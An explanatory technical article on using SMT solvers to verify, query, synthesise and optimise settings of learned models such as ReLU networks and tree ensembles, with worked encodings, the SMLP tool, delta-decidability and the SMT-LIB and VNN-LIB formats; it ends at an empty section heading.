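# Exploring Learned Models with SMT Solvers: Constraints, Assertions and Pareto Optimisation

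## What does it mean to explore a learned model with an SMT solver?

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether a set of arithmetic and logical constraints has a solution. Engineers mostly use these solvers to find errors in software and chip designs. A trained predictor, such as a small neural network, a polynomial or a tree ensemble (a model that adds or averages the outputs of many decision trees), also consists of arithmetic, so it can be written as constraints. Exploring a learned model means using the solver to answer questions such as whether any combination of input values gives a desired output, whether a property holds for all inputs, or which setting is best.

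A typical user is an engineer responsible for the transmitter that sends signals from a processor to a peripheral device. The circuit has several adjustable parameters, and measuring every combination of them would take far too long. So the engineer measures signal quality at some of the combinations, over a range of temperatures, and trains a predictor on the results. This predictor is the *model*, and it stands in for the real circuit, the *system*. The engineer wants one parameter setting that keeps the signal good at every temperature the device will encounter.

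### Testing points and deciding questions

Because the model is quick to evaluate, the obvious way to check a setting is to compute the predicted quality at thousands of temperatures and keep the setting if the worst value is acceptable. This often works, but it covers only the points tried. If the requirement fails on one ten-thousandth of the domain, ten thousand independent random samples will all miss that region with probability 0.9999^10000, or about 37%. A regular grid is little help when there are many variables. Ten levels for each of eight variables already make 100 million points, and a failure can still lie between two of them.

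A solver instead treats the temperature as an unknown and looks for any legal value at which the predicted quality falls below the limit. It returns such a value if one exists. If it finds that none exists, the result holds for the whole range, including the temperatures nobody sampled.

### Formulas, sat and unsat

A formula in this setting is a statement about unknown numbers, built from comparisons with the words "and", "or" and "not". Here is one with two unknowns:

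(p ≤ 0.3 or p ≥ 0.7) and p + t = 1 and t ≥ 0.4

Barrett and Tinelli (2018), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, describe the usual way to build a solver for such formulas. One component handles the logical words, and separate "theory solvers" handle the numbers. On the formula above, the logical component might first try p ≥ 0.7. The arithmetic component then derives that t is at most 0.3, which contradicts t ≥ 0.4, so that branch fails. The other branch, p ≤ 0.3, makes t at least 0.7, which contradicts nothing, so the solver answers *sat* (satisfiable) and returns a solution such as p = 0.3, t = 0.7. If we add the constraint t ≤ 0.6, the second branch fails too and the answer becomes *unsat*. By ruling out two cases, the solver has shown that none of the infinitely many pairs of real numbers satisfies the formula.

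This example uses *linear real arithmetic*, which allows adding real-valued variables, multiplying them by constants and comparing the results, but not multiplying two variables together. Given enough time, procedures for this fragment always end in sat or unsat. However, the number of branches can grow exponentially with the number of "or"s, so in practice a solver sometimes runs out of time without an answer. Many learned models fit into this fragment. A decision tree fits because it is a set of comparisons with constants, and a neural network built from the *ReLU* function max(0, z) fits because the function is linear on each side of zero. Polynomial models need products of variables, which require a more expressive and usually slower kind of arithmetic.

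### "There exists" and "for all"

An ordinary solver call answers a "there exists" question, written with ∃. *Satisfiability Checking* (Ábrahám and Kremer, 2016) defines the whole field by formulas of this type. The engineer's requirement is a "for all" statement, written with ∀, that the quality is acceptable at all temperatures. This holds exactly when there exists no temperature at which the quality is unacceptable, so the solver searches for such a temperature. Sat means that the requirement fails, and the returned value is a *counterexample*. Unsat proves the requirement.

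Things get harder when a question contains both quantifiers, because their order matters. Take an invented model with one adjustable parameter p and a temperature t, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and a predicted quality

y = 1 − max(0, p − t) − max(0, t − p).

This is a neural network with two ReLU neurons. The quality is perfect when p equals t and drops by the distance between them. Compare two statements about it:

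- ∀t ∃p: y = 1. For every temperature there is a setting with perfect quality. This is true, since p = t always works.
- ∃p ∀t: y = 1. There is a setting with perfect quality at every temperature. This is false. Whatever p is, some temperature differs from it.

The first statement is enough for a transmitter that retunes itself whenever it warms up, but an engineer who fixes p at the factory needs the second. Most design questions have this second form, which general solvers struggle with. Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin (2020) published data from Intel transmitters and receivers with a sample ∃∀ formula, and reported that Z3 and CVC4, two leading solvers, cannot solve such formulas directly. Their method uses only quantifier-free solver calls, which alternate between finding a candidate setting and searching for a case where it fails, until no such case exists or no candidates remain.

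### Inputs, knobs and outputs

Before the solver can explore a model, someone must declare which variables the designer controls. The *interface* of a model is its list of named variables with their ranges and types, divided into three groups. An *input* is a variable the environment sets during operation, such as temperature, so a guarantee must hold for all its legal values. A *knob* is a variable the designer fixes beforehand, so the solver may choose its value. An *output* is a variable the model predicts.

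In the Intel data, the channel (0 or 1) and the byte (0 to 7) are labels with no numerical meaning. Timing is a whole number, the remaining parameters are real numbers scaled to the range 0 to 1, and there is one output. The question being asked, rather than the table, determines which columns are knobs. If the engineer may tune each combination of channel and byte separately, the solver can work on one combination at a time. If a single setting has to serve the whole device, channel and byte become inputs, and the setting must work for all sixteen combinations. This requirement is stricter and may have no solution even when each of the sixteen separate problems has one.

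The main tasks also differ in which variables are inputs and which are knobs. In pure verification, every variable is an input. The engineer states an *assertion*, a property that should hold in every legal case, and the solver tries to refute it. In pure optimisation, every variable is a knob. Synthesis has both knobs to choose and inputs to cover. The tasks for the two-neuron model above are as follows.

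| Task | To choose | To cover | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | nothing | p and t | Is y ≥ 0.4 in every case? | No: p = 0, t = 1 gives y = 0 |
| Optimisation | p and t | nothing | How large can y be? | 1, wherever p = t |
| Synthesis | p | t | Which p keeps y ≥ 0.4 at every t? | Any p from 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Optimised synthesis | p | t | Which p has the best worst case? | p = 0.5, where y never falls below 0.5 |

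The second and fourth rows show why the distinction between knobs and inputs matters. An engineer who treats temperature as a knob will report a quality of 1, which the device reaches only at favourable temperatures. With temperature as an input, the engineer can guarantee at most 0.5. A simpler task, the *query*, is to find one case that meets a condition, such as any p and t with y ≥ 0.9. Verification often follows the other tasks, with the knobs fixed at a chosen value. For example, the assertion that failed in the first row holds at p = 0.5.

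In real designs, the setting must also work when the manufactured part deviates slightly from it, so the exploration has to cover those deviations too.

### From fitted polynomials to solvers

Engineers were optimising fitted models long before they had solvers for them. In 1951 the statistician George Box and the chemist K. B. Wilson published the founding paper of response-surface methodology. Box (1999), in *Statistics as a Catalyst to Learning by Scientific Method Part II*, recalls that engineers at the British chemical company ICI derided statistically designed experiments, because to them the term meant one enormous experiment, planned in full when they knew least. Box and Wilson worked in small steps instead. They fitted a first-degree polynomial to a handful of runs, moved the process in the direction of steepest improvement, and fitted again. Near the top they switched to a second-degree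 polynomial, which shows whether there is a maximum, a minimum or a ridge. Then they made more runs to check that the interesting features were real. In a demonstration with paper helicopters, this approach raised the flight time from 2.23 to 3.47 seconds in 21 runs.

A quadratic has a simple formula for its peak, but a neural network or a forest of decision trees has no such formula for its best point, and the usual tools for optimising these models rely on sampling. Bayesian optimisation, the most popular of them, estimates the function statistically from the points tried so far and uses the estimate to pick the next one. *Combining Constraint Solving and Bayesian Techniques for System Optimization* (Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin, 2022) points out that this method tends to find good points quickly but has drawbacks for design work, because nothing bounds how far those points lie from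 the true optimum, and a point right next to a good one may be bad.

In 2010, Pulina and Tacchella used a solver to check a neural network for an industrial robot arm, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*. They knew of no earlier attempt to formally verify a learned function. The network, which had only three hidden neurons, predicted the position of the arm's tip along one axis from six joint angles. They trained it on 141 simulated examples, all with positions within 0.35 m of the centre, and wanted proof that its predictions would never leave that range. The network was good by the usual standards, with a typical error of 0.024 m and a worst error of 0.123 m on examples held out of training.

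The solver still found joint angles at which the prediction left the range, and it kept finding them when Pulina and Tacchella widened the limit to 0.45 m and then to 0.55 m. The tightest limit they could prove was 0.575 m, which is 64% wider than they wanted. Each check took less than seven seconds. Even for a network this small, a low average error was a poor guide to the worst case.

At one weak spot the solver found, the network predicted 0.484 m where the simulator gave 0.17 m, so the fault was in the model and the arm itself would have stayed well inside its range. Pulina and Tacchella added that point to the training data with its correct value, retrained, and could then prove a limit of 0.4 m. Adding a second point found the same way lowered the limit to 0.355 m. In the first round they also retrained ten networks with a random extra point each, and the best of these reached only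 0.47 m. These results come from one small network and one data set, and they had no theory of why the method worked. Retraining also sometimes destroyed a guarantee they had already proved, so every new version of a model needs a new check.

Research since then has concentrated on neural networks. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) found that the large majority of methods verify trained networks, with less work on tree ensembles. Most of this research is verification in the narrow sense of the table's first row. Choosing knobs, which the tool SMLP addresses, has received less attention.

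### SMLP

Franz Brauße and Konstantin Korovin at the University of Manchester and Zurab Khasidashvili at Intel developed SMLP, the Symbolic Machine Learning Prover. They set out its core method, for networks with ReLU neurons, in the 2020 paper *Selecting Stable Safe Configurations for Systems Modelled by Neural Networks*. The 2022 paper added Bayesian optimisation to guess candidate settings and counterexamples quickly, and left the proofs to the solver. It reported searches on six neural-network models of transmitters and receivers from Intel's Electrical Validation Lab. With the solver alone, none of the six searches finished within two days. With Bayesian guesses for both candidates and counterexamples, three finished, the fastest in about nine minutes and the slowest in about two hours and twenty minutes.

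*SMLP*, the user manual by Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin (2024), presents the tool as general-purpose because it needs only a table of data suitable for training a model, usually samples of the system's inputs and outputs. SMLP trains the model with standard Python libraries, translates it into a formula and passes the formula to a solver. According to the SMLP-Systems documentation on GitHub, the default solver is Z3, and users can plug in others such as MathSAT. The algorithms for verification, synthesis and optimisation are written in Python and use a C++ library that builds the formulas and runs the solvers. SMLP also has tools for choosing which points to simulate, selecting the variables that matter and tracing the root causes of bad outcomes.

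SMLP supports neural networks, decision trees, random forests and polynomials, and users can also enter a polynomial expression instead of training a model. The *SMLP* page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, offers version 1.1.1 for Python 3.11 on Linux and macOS, and lists features for language models and AI agents as "coming soon". The software is open source, and its GitHub documentation includes two optimisation runs on Intel transmitter data, one with a decision tree and one with a neural network, that usually take one to three hours.

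Intel has used SMLP to optimise the layout and signal integrity of chip packages and circuit boards. This use was reported by SMLP's developers, one of whom works at Intel, and an Intel grant supported the 2022 research. Their reports are good evidence that the tool can handle real engineering data, but weaker evidence that it gives better results than Intel's engineers would otherwise have achieved.

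### Which questions the method can answer

The engineer with the transmitter can find out whether any setting reaches a given quality, whether the quality at a chosen setting ever drops below a limit, which setting has the best worst case over all temperatures, and how much quality they would have to give up for a cheaper or faster design. They have to express each question as a statement about the model's variables within their declared ranges. The basic method can't show how often a failure will occur, because it treats a temperature that comes up once in ten years the same as one that comes up every day. The answers are also about the model rather than the transmitter, which the engineer still has to measure. Urban and Miné make the same point about model checking, an older technique for verifying hardware and software designs. They note that its guarantees hold for the model and do not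 carry over by themselves to the original system.

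## How is a trained model turned into a formula?

A trained model is a file of numbers plus a program that computes outputs from them. A solver can't run that program on an unknown value, such as a temperature, so it needs a formula that relates the variables. Brauße and colleagues write this formula as φ_M(p, x, y), which is true exactly when the model M, given the knobs p and the inputs x, returns the outputs y. The declared ranges and the condition of interest are further constraints, joined to φ_M with "and".

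### Trees, ensembles and boosting machines

A decision tree compares one variable at a time with a threshold and ends in a leaf that holds a number. Solvers accept a matching expression, If(c, a, b), which equals a when the condition c holds and b otherwise. A short recursive procedure, started at the root, translates a whole tree:

- Encode(n) = w, if n is a leaf with the value w.
- Encode(n) = If(v < θ, Encode(left child), Encode(right child)), if n compares the variable v with the threshold θ.

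Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, applied this procedure to models that predict whether the ground will slide sideways in an earthquake. The training data cover 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. Each site has four variables: the groundwater depth g, the distance ℓ to the nearest free face (such as a river bank), the slope s and the peak ground acceleration a. Kumar illustrates the encoding with two small trees:

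h₁ = If(g < 2.5, If(a < 0.42, 0.3, 0.5), If(a < 0.42, −0.1, 0.05))

h₂ = If(ℓ < 1.0, 0.2, −0.3)

The model predicts sliding when h₁ + h₂ is positive. Suppose an engineer asks whether it ever predicts sliding where the groundwater is deeper than 5 m. The constraint g > 5 rules out the left half of the first tree, which leaves four possible sums: 0.1, 0.25, −0.4 and −0.25. Both positive sums occur where ℓ < 1.0, so this toy model predicts sliding at every such site within 1 km of a free face.

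Kumar's full model has 100 gradient-boosted trees of depth 5. Its output is f = β₀ + h₁ + … + h₁₀₀, where β₀ is a constant called the base score and hᵢ is the output of tree i. A tree of depth 5 has at most 32 leaves, so the model could have had 3,200, but it has 2,380 because not every branch reaches full depth. The formula for a random forest averages the trees' outputs instead of adding them. The formula grows in proportion to the number of trees, but the number of leaf combinations the solver may have to consider can grow much faster.

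*Formal Verification of Decision-Tree Ensemble Model …* (Sato, Kuruma and colleagues, 2019) also writes trees as formulas, but gives each tree its own output variable and uses one implication for every path from root to leaf. The first path above becomes "if g < 2.5 and a < 0.42, then y₁ = 0.3". A last equation sets y to the sum or the average of the tree outputs. The two forms have the same solutions. The implications repeat the comparisons near the root on many paths, but they give the solver a named variable for each tree.

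Kumar also encoded an Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a model that adds up one score for each variable and one for each pair of variables:

f = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fᵢ is a lookup table. Training divides the variable's range into bins and stores one score per bin, so the table becomes a chain of If-terms, If(v < b₁, s₁, If(v < b₂, s₂, …)). A table for a pair of variables needs chains in both dimensions. Kumar merged neighbouring bins with equal scores, which reduced the 4,043 single-variable bins to about 2,900 If-terms. The six pairs of the four variables added about 23,400 more. People choose EBMs because they can plot and read each table, but this EBM's formula is roughly eleven times as large as that of the 100 trees.

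Both of Kumar's models end with the logistic function, which converts f into a probability. The formula can leave this function out, because the probability exceeds 50% exactly when f > 0. Other thresholds can be converted in the same way, so a probability of at least 90% means f ≥ ln 9, or about 2.1972. Solvers for linear arithmetic use rational constants, so to prove that the model never reaches 90%, one would round ln 9 down and search for an input with f ≥ 2.197. An unsat answer would then also rule out f ≥ ln 9.

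### ReLU networks

For neural networks, Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin (2024), in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, use two variables per hidden neuron: b for the weighted sum that arrives at the neuron and h for its output. A linear equation defines b. The ReLU step h = max(0, b) then becomes

h ≥ 0 and h ≥ b and (h = 0 or h = b).

The first two parts make h at least as large as the maximum, and the third forces it to equal one of the two candidates. An output neuron needs only a linear equation.

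Take a network with one knob p from 0 to 2, one input x from 0 to 1 and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = max(0, p − x), h₂ = max(0, x − 0.5), y = 2h₁ − h₂ + 1

Its complete formula is the conjunction of these lines:

- 0 ≤ p ≤ 2 and 0 ≤ x ≤ 1
- b₁ = p − x, h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ b₁, (h₁ = 0 or h₁ = b₁)
- b₂ = x − 0.5, h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ b₂, (h₂ = 0 or h₂ = b₂)
- y = 2h₁ − h₂ + 1

Choosing one side of each "or" gives four cases, and in each of them y is an ordinary linear expression.

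| h₁ | h₂ | Where the case applies | y | Values of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p − x | x − 0.5 | p ≥ x and x ≥ 0.5 | 2p − 3x + 1.5 | 0.5 to 4 |
| p − x | 0 | p ≥ x and x ≤ 0.5 | 2p − 2x + 1 | 1 to 5 |
| 0 | x − 0.5 | p ≤ x and x ≥ 0.5 | 1.5 − x | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0 | 0 | p ≤ x and x ≤ 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

At p = 1.2 and x = 0.7, for example, the network computes h₁ = 0.5, h₂ = 0.2 and y = 1.8, and the first row also gives 2.4 − 2.1 + 1.5 = 1.8. The cases overlap at their borders but give the same value there. Where p = x, both the first and the third row give 1.5 − x.

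Each neuron adds a two-way choice, so n neurons have up to 2ⁿ cases. The declared ranges often rule some of them out. If p ran from 1 to 2, then p − x could never be negative, and the encoder could replace the first "or" with the equation h₁ = p − x, leaving only two cases.

### Polynomials, whole numbers, categories and scaled data

A polynomial model is the simplest to write down, since it already is an equation, such as

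y = 1 + 2p − p² + 0.5px.

The model's equation has no cases, but it multiplies unknowns together. Fixing the knob can remove these products. At p = 1 the equation becomes y = 2 + 0.5x, which is linear, so checking a given setting of this model is easier than searching for a good one.

In SMLP, the user declares each variable as real, integer or a set of categories. According to the manual by Brauße and colleagues, SMLP by default numbers the categories and replaces each with its integer before training. The formula then has to restrict the variable to those integers, or the solver could return a transmitter setting for "channel 0.5", which the network can evaluate but the device does not have. Numbering also imposes an order on the categories. A network or polynomial trained on suppliers numbered 0, 1 and 2 treats supplier 1 as lying between the other two, and the formula reproduces this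 order.

An engineer can also limit a knob to a *grid*, a list of allowed values such as 2, 4 and 7, which becomes (p₁ = 2 or p₁ = 4 or p₁ = 7). The solver applies all constraints at once, so they can combine in unintended ways. The manual's example file uses this grid together with the constraint "p₁ = 4, or p₁ = 8 and p₂ > 3". The value 8 is not on the grid, so only p₁ = 4 remains. In a real design, a mistake like this would shrink the search and be easy to miss. If the constraints contradict each other, the solver returns unsat for every query, and every assertion appears to be proved. It is therefore sensible to check first whether any legal case exists.

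Most networks train better on scaled data, and the scaling belongs in the formula too. SMLP can use *min-max scaling*, which maps the smallest value in the training data to 0 and the largest to 1:

x′ = (x − min) / (max − min)

If temperatures range from −40 to 100 °C, a reading of 30 °C is scaled to 70/140 = 0.5. If the formula omits the scaling equation, the network it describes receives 30 instead of 0.5. A scaled output needs the reverse equation, y = min + y′ (max − min). Both equations are linear because min and max are constants, so scaling doesn't make the arithmetic harder.

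For systems with several outputs, SMLP can train one model for all of them or a separate model for each. Separate models are likely to be more accurate, according to Brauße and colleagues, but a shared model has a smaller formula, at least with the same training settings.

### Which arithmetic each model needs

A class of questions is *decidable* if some procedure always stops with the right answer. Whether questions about a model are decidable depends on the operations in its formula.

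| Model | What its formula contains | Arithmetic | What a solver can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees, forests, boosted trees, EBMs | If-terms and sums | Linear | An exact answer, given enough time |
| ReLU networks | Linear equations and one "or" per neuron | Linear | An exact answer, given enough time |
| Polynomials over the reals | Products of variables | Polynomial | An exact answer, often at a very high cost |
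| Networks with sigmoid or tanh neurons | The exponential function | Smooth functions | An answer up to a chosen tolerance, if all ranges are bounded |

The logician Alfred Tarski proved that polynomial arithmetic over the real numbers is decidable. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) explain in *δ-Decidability over the Reals* why this result has helped less in practice than people hoped. The general method removes the quantifiers "there exists" and "for all" from a formula one by one, and its worst-case complexity is doubly exponential even when the formula is linear. Many practical problems also involve functions that are not polynomials.

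A linear formula remains decidable when its variables are integers. Polynomial equations over unbounded integers are undecidable, but they become decidable when each variable has a declared range, such as 3 to 7, because there are only finitely many values to try.

The condition can also put a question in a harder class than the model alone would. SMLP's example file contains the assertion (y₂³ + p₂)/2 > 6. Even if y₂ comes from a decision tree, the cube makes this a question in polynomial arithmetic.

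### Smooth functions and δ-decidability

The sigmoid function, s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When it appears only at the output of a network, the property can refer to the sigmoid's input instead, as with Kumar's logistic function. Zavatteri and colleagues do the same. Sigmoids in hidden layers stay in the formula, which then contains the exponential function. Gao and colleagues note that adding the sine function to real arithmetic makes even plain "there exists" questions undecidable. Logicians have proved real arithmetic with the exponential function decidable only by assuming Schanuel's conjecture, a statement in number theory.

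The same three researchers, in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (2012), avoid the obstacle by asking for slightly less. They first rewrite every constraint as an equation of the form f(x) = 0. An inequality g(x) ≥ 0 becomes g(x) − v = 0 with a new variable v that is not negative. Then they choose a small positive number δ and define the *δ-weakening* of the formula, in which |f(x)| ≤ δ replaces each f(x) = 0. For an inequality, this amounts to accepting g(x) ≥ −δ. A *δ-complete* procedure always stops with one of two answers:

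- *unsat*: the original formula has no solution.
- *δ-sat*: the weakened formula has a solution.

If both are true, the procedure may return either. For example, the constraint s(z) ≥ 0.994 has no solution for z between −5 and 5, because the largest value of s(z) in that range is s(5) ≈ 0.9933. With δ = 0.001, the constraint weakens to s(z) ≥ 0.993, which z = 5 satisfies, so a solver may answer δ-sat even though the original constraint has no solution. With δ = 0.0001, it weakens only to s(z) ≥ 0.9939, which still has no solution, so the solver must answer unsat.

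A short proof shows that such a procedure exists. Over a bounded range, one can compute a grid so fine that no function in the formula changes by more than δ/4 between any point and a nearby grid point. The procedure evaluates the functions at every grid point with an error below δ/8. If the formula has an exact solution, the computed values at a nearby grid point are all smaller than 3δ/8 in size. So if no grid point has such values, the answer is unsat. If one does, the true values there are smaller than δ/2, and the answer is δ-sat. The proof uses both the bounded ranges and the tolerance, and Gao and colleagues show that the general problem becomes undecidable if either is removed.

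This grid would be impractical. The sigmoid has a slope of at most 1/4, so the example with δ = 0.001 needs about 10,000 points for one variable, and a problem with three similar variables would need a trillion. Practical solvers instead work with whole intervals and discard those that can't contain a solution. One such solver is dReal, which *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) describes as an implementation of the δ-complete approach that also produces proofs of its answers. The original theory covers bounded formulas with any mixture of "there exists" and "for all". In *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals*, Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao (2018) developed practical algorithms for formulas with both quantifiers, which is the form that questions about knobs take.

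An unsat answer is exact, so it proves an assertion about the sigmoid network whatever the value of δ. A δ-sat answer to the same check may be a false alarm, although Gao and colleagues argue that a design that fails after a tiny numerical change is hardly safe.

In SMLP, δ is a margin, measured as a distance between knob settings. After finding a counterexample, the search stays at least that much further away from it, which makes the search terminate. Gao and colleagues instead use δ for a tolerance on the values of functions in the formula. A run on a ReLU network has a margin δ but no tolerance, because linear arithmetic doesn't need one.

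### Testing the formula against the model

A solver can prove a property of a formula that doesn't match the model, and its answer won't reveal the mismatch. The basic test is to fix the inputs and knobs at known values, have the solver compute y, and compare the result with the original program. Kumar compared the EBM's formula with the EBM itself on 20 samples, and they agreed to within 10⁻¹². This is good evidence that the constant, the sums and the handling of bins are right. However, each sample uses only four single-variable entries and six pair entries, so 20 samples check at most 200 of about 26,000 entries and could miss an error in a rarely used table.

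Kumar also ran every counterexample through the actual model, which catches any encoding error that produces a false counterexample. An unsat answer gives no counterexample to replay, so proofs depend much more heavily on testing the encoding beforehand. Test points close to the thresholds are especially useful, as are points outside the range of the training data if the declared ranges allow them.

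Tree ensembles offer several easy mistakes:

- **The base score.** The popular library XGBoost stores β₀ separately from the trees. An encoder that reads only the list of trees shifts every output by the same constant.
- **The comparison.** XGBoost goes left when the value is below the threshold, while other libraries also go left when the two are equal. ONNX, a widely used file format for trained models, allows six kinds of comparison, as the description of ONNX's *TreeEnsembleClassifier* lists them.
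- **Missing values.** The same description gives each node a setting for the branch that a missing value follows. A formula over ordinary numbers has no missing values, so it covers only complete inputs.
- **The final step.** ONNX files also record how to combine the trees and whether to apply a function such as the logistic at the end. An encoder that reads a probability as if it were f will test the wrong threshold.
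- **Number precision.** XGBoost uses 32-bit numbers and the solver exact ones, so Kumar converted all thresholds and features to 32-bit values first.

The solver can compare two encodings of a tree model, such as nested If-terms and path implications, by searching the whole domain for an input at which their outputs differ. If the result is unsat, the encodings are equivalent over that domain. This check would not detect a base score omitted from both encodings.

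### File formats

Most SMT solvers read SMT-LIB, a common language for formulas. The question whether the two-neuron network can ever predict less than 0.6 looks like this:

```
(set-logic QF_LRA)
(declare-const p Real)
(declare-const x Real)
(define-fun relu ((z Real)) Real (ite (<= z 0.0) 0.0 z))
(define-fun y () Real
  (+ (- (* 2.0 (relu (- p x))) (relu (- x 0.5))) 1.0))
(assert (and (<= 0.0 p) (<= p 2.0) (<= 0.0 x) (<= x 1.0)))
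(assert (< y 0.6))
(check-sat)
```

The first line sets the logic to quantifier-free linear real arithmetic, and "ite" is the If-term. Operators come before their arguments, so (- p x) means p − x. The result is sat, for instance with p = 0, x = 1 and y = 0.5.

The current version of SMT-LIB is 2.7, which appeared in February 2025. Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli (2026) issued the latest revision of its reference document, *The SMT-LIB Standard*, on 27 March 2026. Version 2.7 adds functions that can be passed as values and declarations that work for several data types, but a model like this one needs neither. Files written for version 2.6 remain valid, apart from a few symbols with new meanings. Version 3 will use a more expressive logic. Norrman (2026) asked about its progress in *Question about the current state of SMT-LIB 3*, and Cesare Tinelli replied in March that it had no official reference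 document yet but that a first one should follow within months.

An SMT-LIB file contains the whole problem, including the weights of the model. Specialised verifiers for neural networks usually take two files instead: the model in ONNX, and the property in VNN-LIB, a language that the yearly verification competition VNN-COMP uses. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, explain that the files are deliberately separate so that the verifier can check the same model file that runs in the product. Users don't have to translate the model themselves, although each verifier still does so internally.

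The drawback of ONNX is that it has no formal definition of what a model computes, and its operators change over time. According to the ONNX release notes, for example, version 1.21 changed whole-number division to drop the fraction, so −7 divided by 2 gives −3, whereas rounding down would give −4. LF AI & Data, the Linux Foundation body that hosts ONNX, said the change settled a long-standing ambiguity. ONNX has also retired its older regression operator for tree models in favour of a new one called TreeEnsemble, so an encoder may have to handle both.

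VNN-LIB had problems of its own. Version 1.0 had no precise grammar, and different verifiers accepted incompatible variants. It allowed only one network with one input and one output, and had no way to state which kind of numbers the verifier should assume. Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the replacement on 14 December 2025, together with ready-made parsers for C++, Python and Julia. After a line with the version number, the same question about the two-neuron network reads:

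```
(declare-network toy
  (declare-input V real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (and (>= V[0] 0.0) (<= V[0] 2.0)))
(assert (and (>= V[1] 0.0) (<= V[1] 1.0)))
(assert (< Y[0] 0.6))
```

Here V[0] is p and V[1] is x, and the weights are in the ONNX file. The word "real" lets the verifier treat the network's arithmetic as exact, even though the running code rounds. A query can also refer to hidden neurons or to several networks at once, for example to compare a network with its retrained version.

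Roy and colleagues define the meaning of the language without tying it to one version of ONNX. They list what any model format must supply, such as its number types and the function each model computes, and build the rest on that list. When ONNX changes, only the description of ONNX has to change. They also formalised the whole standard in Agda, a program for checking proofs, to make sure it is consistent.

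Assertions in VNN-LIB 2.0 contain no quantifiers, and a query always checks whether some input satisfies all of them. The language therefore cannot mark p as a knob and x as an input, so finding a p that works for every x takes a series of queries.

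## How does a solver find a wanted case or prove an assertion?

For a query, the solver receives the model's formula φ_M, the legal domain D (the declared ranges and any further assumptions) and the wanted condition C, all joined with "and". For an assertion P, it receives "not P" in place of the wanted condition:

- Query: φ_M(p, x, y) and D(p, x) and C(p, x, y)
- Assertion: φ_M(p, x, y) and D(p, x) and not P(p, x, y)

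A solution to the first formula is an example of what the engineer wanted, and a solution to the second is a counterexample to P. If the second formula is unsatisfiable, P holds everywhere in D, but it may not hold outside D.

Many assertions have the form "if A, then B". The solver checks the negation by looking for a case where A is true and B is false. An unsat answer to a query for a wanted case is also useful, because it shows that the model can't meet the engineer's requirements. According to Brauße and colleagues, the usual next step is to relax the requirements and run the query again.

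### Proposing, testing and learning

The two-neuron network from the previous section computes h₁ = max(0, p − x), h₂ = max(0, x − 0.5) and y = 2h₁ − h₂ + 1, with p from 0 to 2 and x from 0 to 1. Its formula contains two choices, (h₁ = 0 or h₁ = p − x) and (h₂ = 0 or h₂ = x − 0.5), and requires each h to be at least as large as both of its candidates. Suppose an engineer wants a case with y ≥ 3. The search might go like this:

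1. The logical component proposes h₁ = 0. The arithmetic component then has y = 1 − h₂, and h₂ is never negative, so y is at most 1. This contradicts y ≥ 3.
2. The contradiction arose before any choice about h₂, so it applies to both options for h₂. The solver adds "h₁ ≠ 0" to the formula, which removes two of the four cases.
3. Only h₁ = p − x remains. The logical component proposes h₂ = 0, which requires x ≤ 0.5, and the arithmetic component has to satisfy 2(p − x) + 1 ≥ 3. It finds p = 1 and x = 0, with y = 3, so the answer is sat.

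The solver stops at the first solution it finds. This network can reach y = 5, at p = 2 and x = 0, but the query didn't require the largest value.

To prove the assertion y ≥ 0, the solver searches for a case with y < 0:

1. The logical component proposes h₂ = 0. Then y = 2h₁ + 1, which is at least 1 whatever h₁ is. The solver adds "h₂ ≠ 0".
2. Only h₂ = x − 0.5 remains, so y = 2h₁ − x + 1.5. Since h₁ ≥ 0 and x ≤ 1, y is at least 0.5, again whatever h₁ is. No options are left, and the answer is unsat.

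Two pieces of arithmetic have covered all four cases, and with them infinitely many pairs of p and x.

*A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (Monniaux, 2016) explains how real solvers organise this work. The logical component treats each comparison only as a label that can be true or false. When its choices lead to a contradiction, the arithmetic component returns a small set of comparisons that can't all be true, and the solver records that at least one of them must be false. This record, called a *learned clause*, prunes every later branch that would repeat the same combination. The arithmetic component also tests partial sets of choices, and sometimes finds that they already decide another comparison. The method is called CDCL(T), for conflict-driven clause learning with a theory T such as linear arithmetic. Z3 and cvc5, the successor of CVC4, mainly use it for linear constraints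 over whole numbers, according to *SMT(LIA) Sampling with High Diversity* (2025).

For linear constraints over real numbers, the arithmetic component usually runs a version of the simplex algorithm. It keeps a table of equations and a current value for every variable. If a value lies outside its bounds, the algorithm moves it to the nearest bound and rearranges the equations to match. It continues until all values fit or one equation can't hold within the bounds. In the proof above, that equation would be y = 2h₁ − x + 1.5. Its coefficients give the number of times to use each bound when checking the result by hand. Using h₁ ≥ 0 twice and x ≤ 1 once gives y ≥ 0.5, which contradicts y < 0.

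Monniaux points out that a separate, simpler program can check such recipes, which is useful because a highly optimised solver is likely to contain bugs. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a neural network for drug delivery, lists a solver bug among the things that could invalidate its proof. Rounding is less of a concern because most SMT solvers calculate with exact fractions. Most specialised verifiers for neural networks use floating-point numbers instead, and Brauße and colleagues warn that these can quickly accumulate errors.

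Learning from contradictions doesn't always help. Monniaux gives the example of a process with n stages, each of which offers two routes. One route has a step of at most 2 minutes followed by a step of at most 3, and the other has them in the reverse order. A person sees at once that the whole process can't take more than 5n minutes, because no stage takes more than 5. But a CDCL(T) solver can't learn this 5-minute bound, because it builds its learned clauses only from comparisons that already occur in the formula. It has to refute every combination of routes separately, which means more than a million for 20 stages. Adding the 5-minute bounds to the formula removes the difficulty. A model that adds up the outputs of many trees can cause the same kind of trouble, and similar bounds on its parts can help.

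### Assertions that pass for the wrong reason

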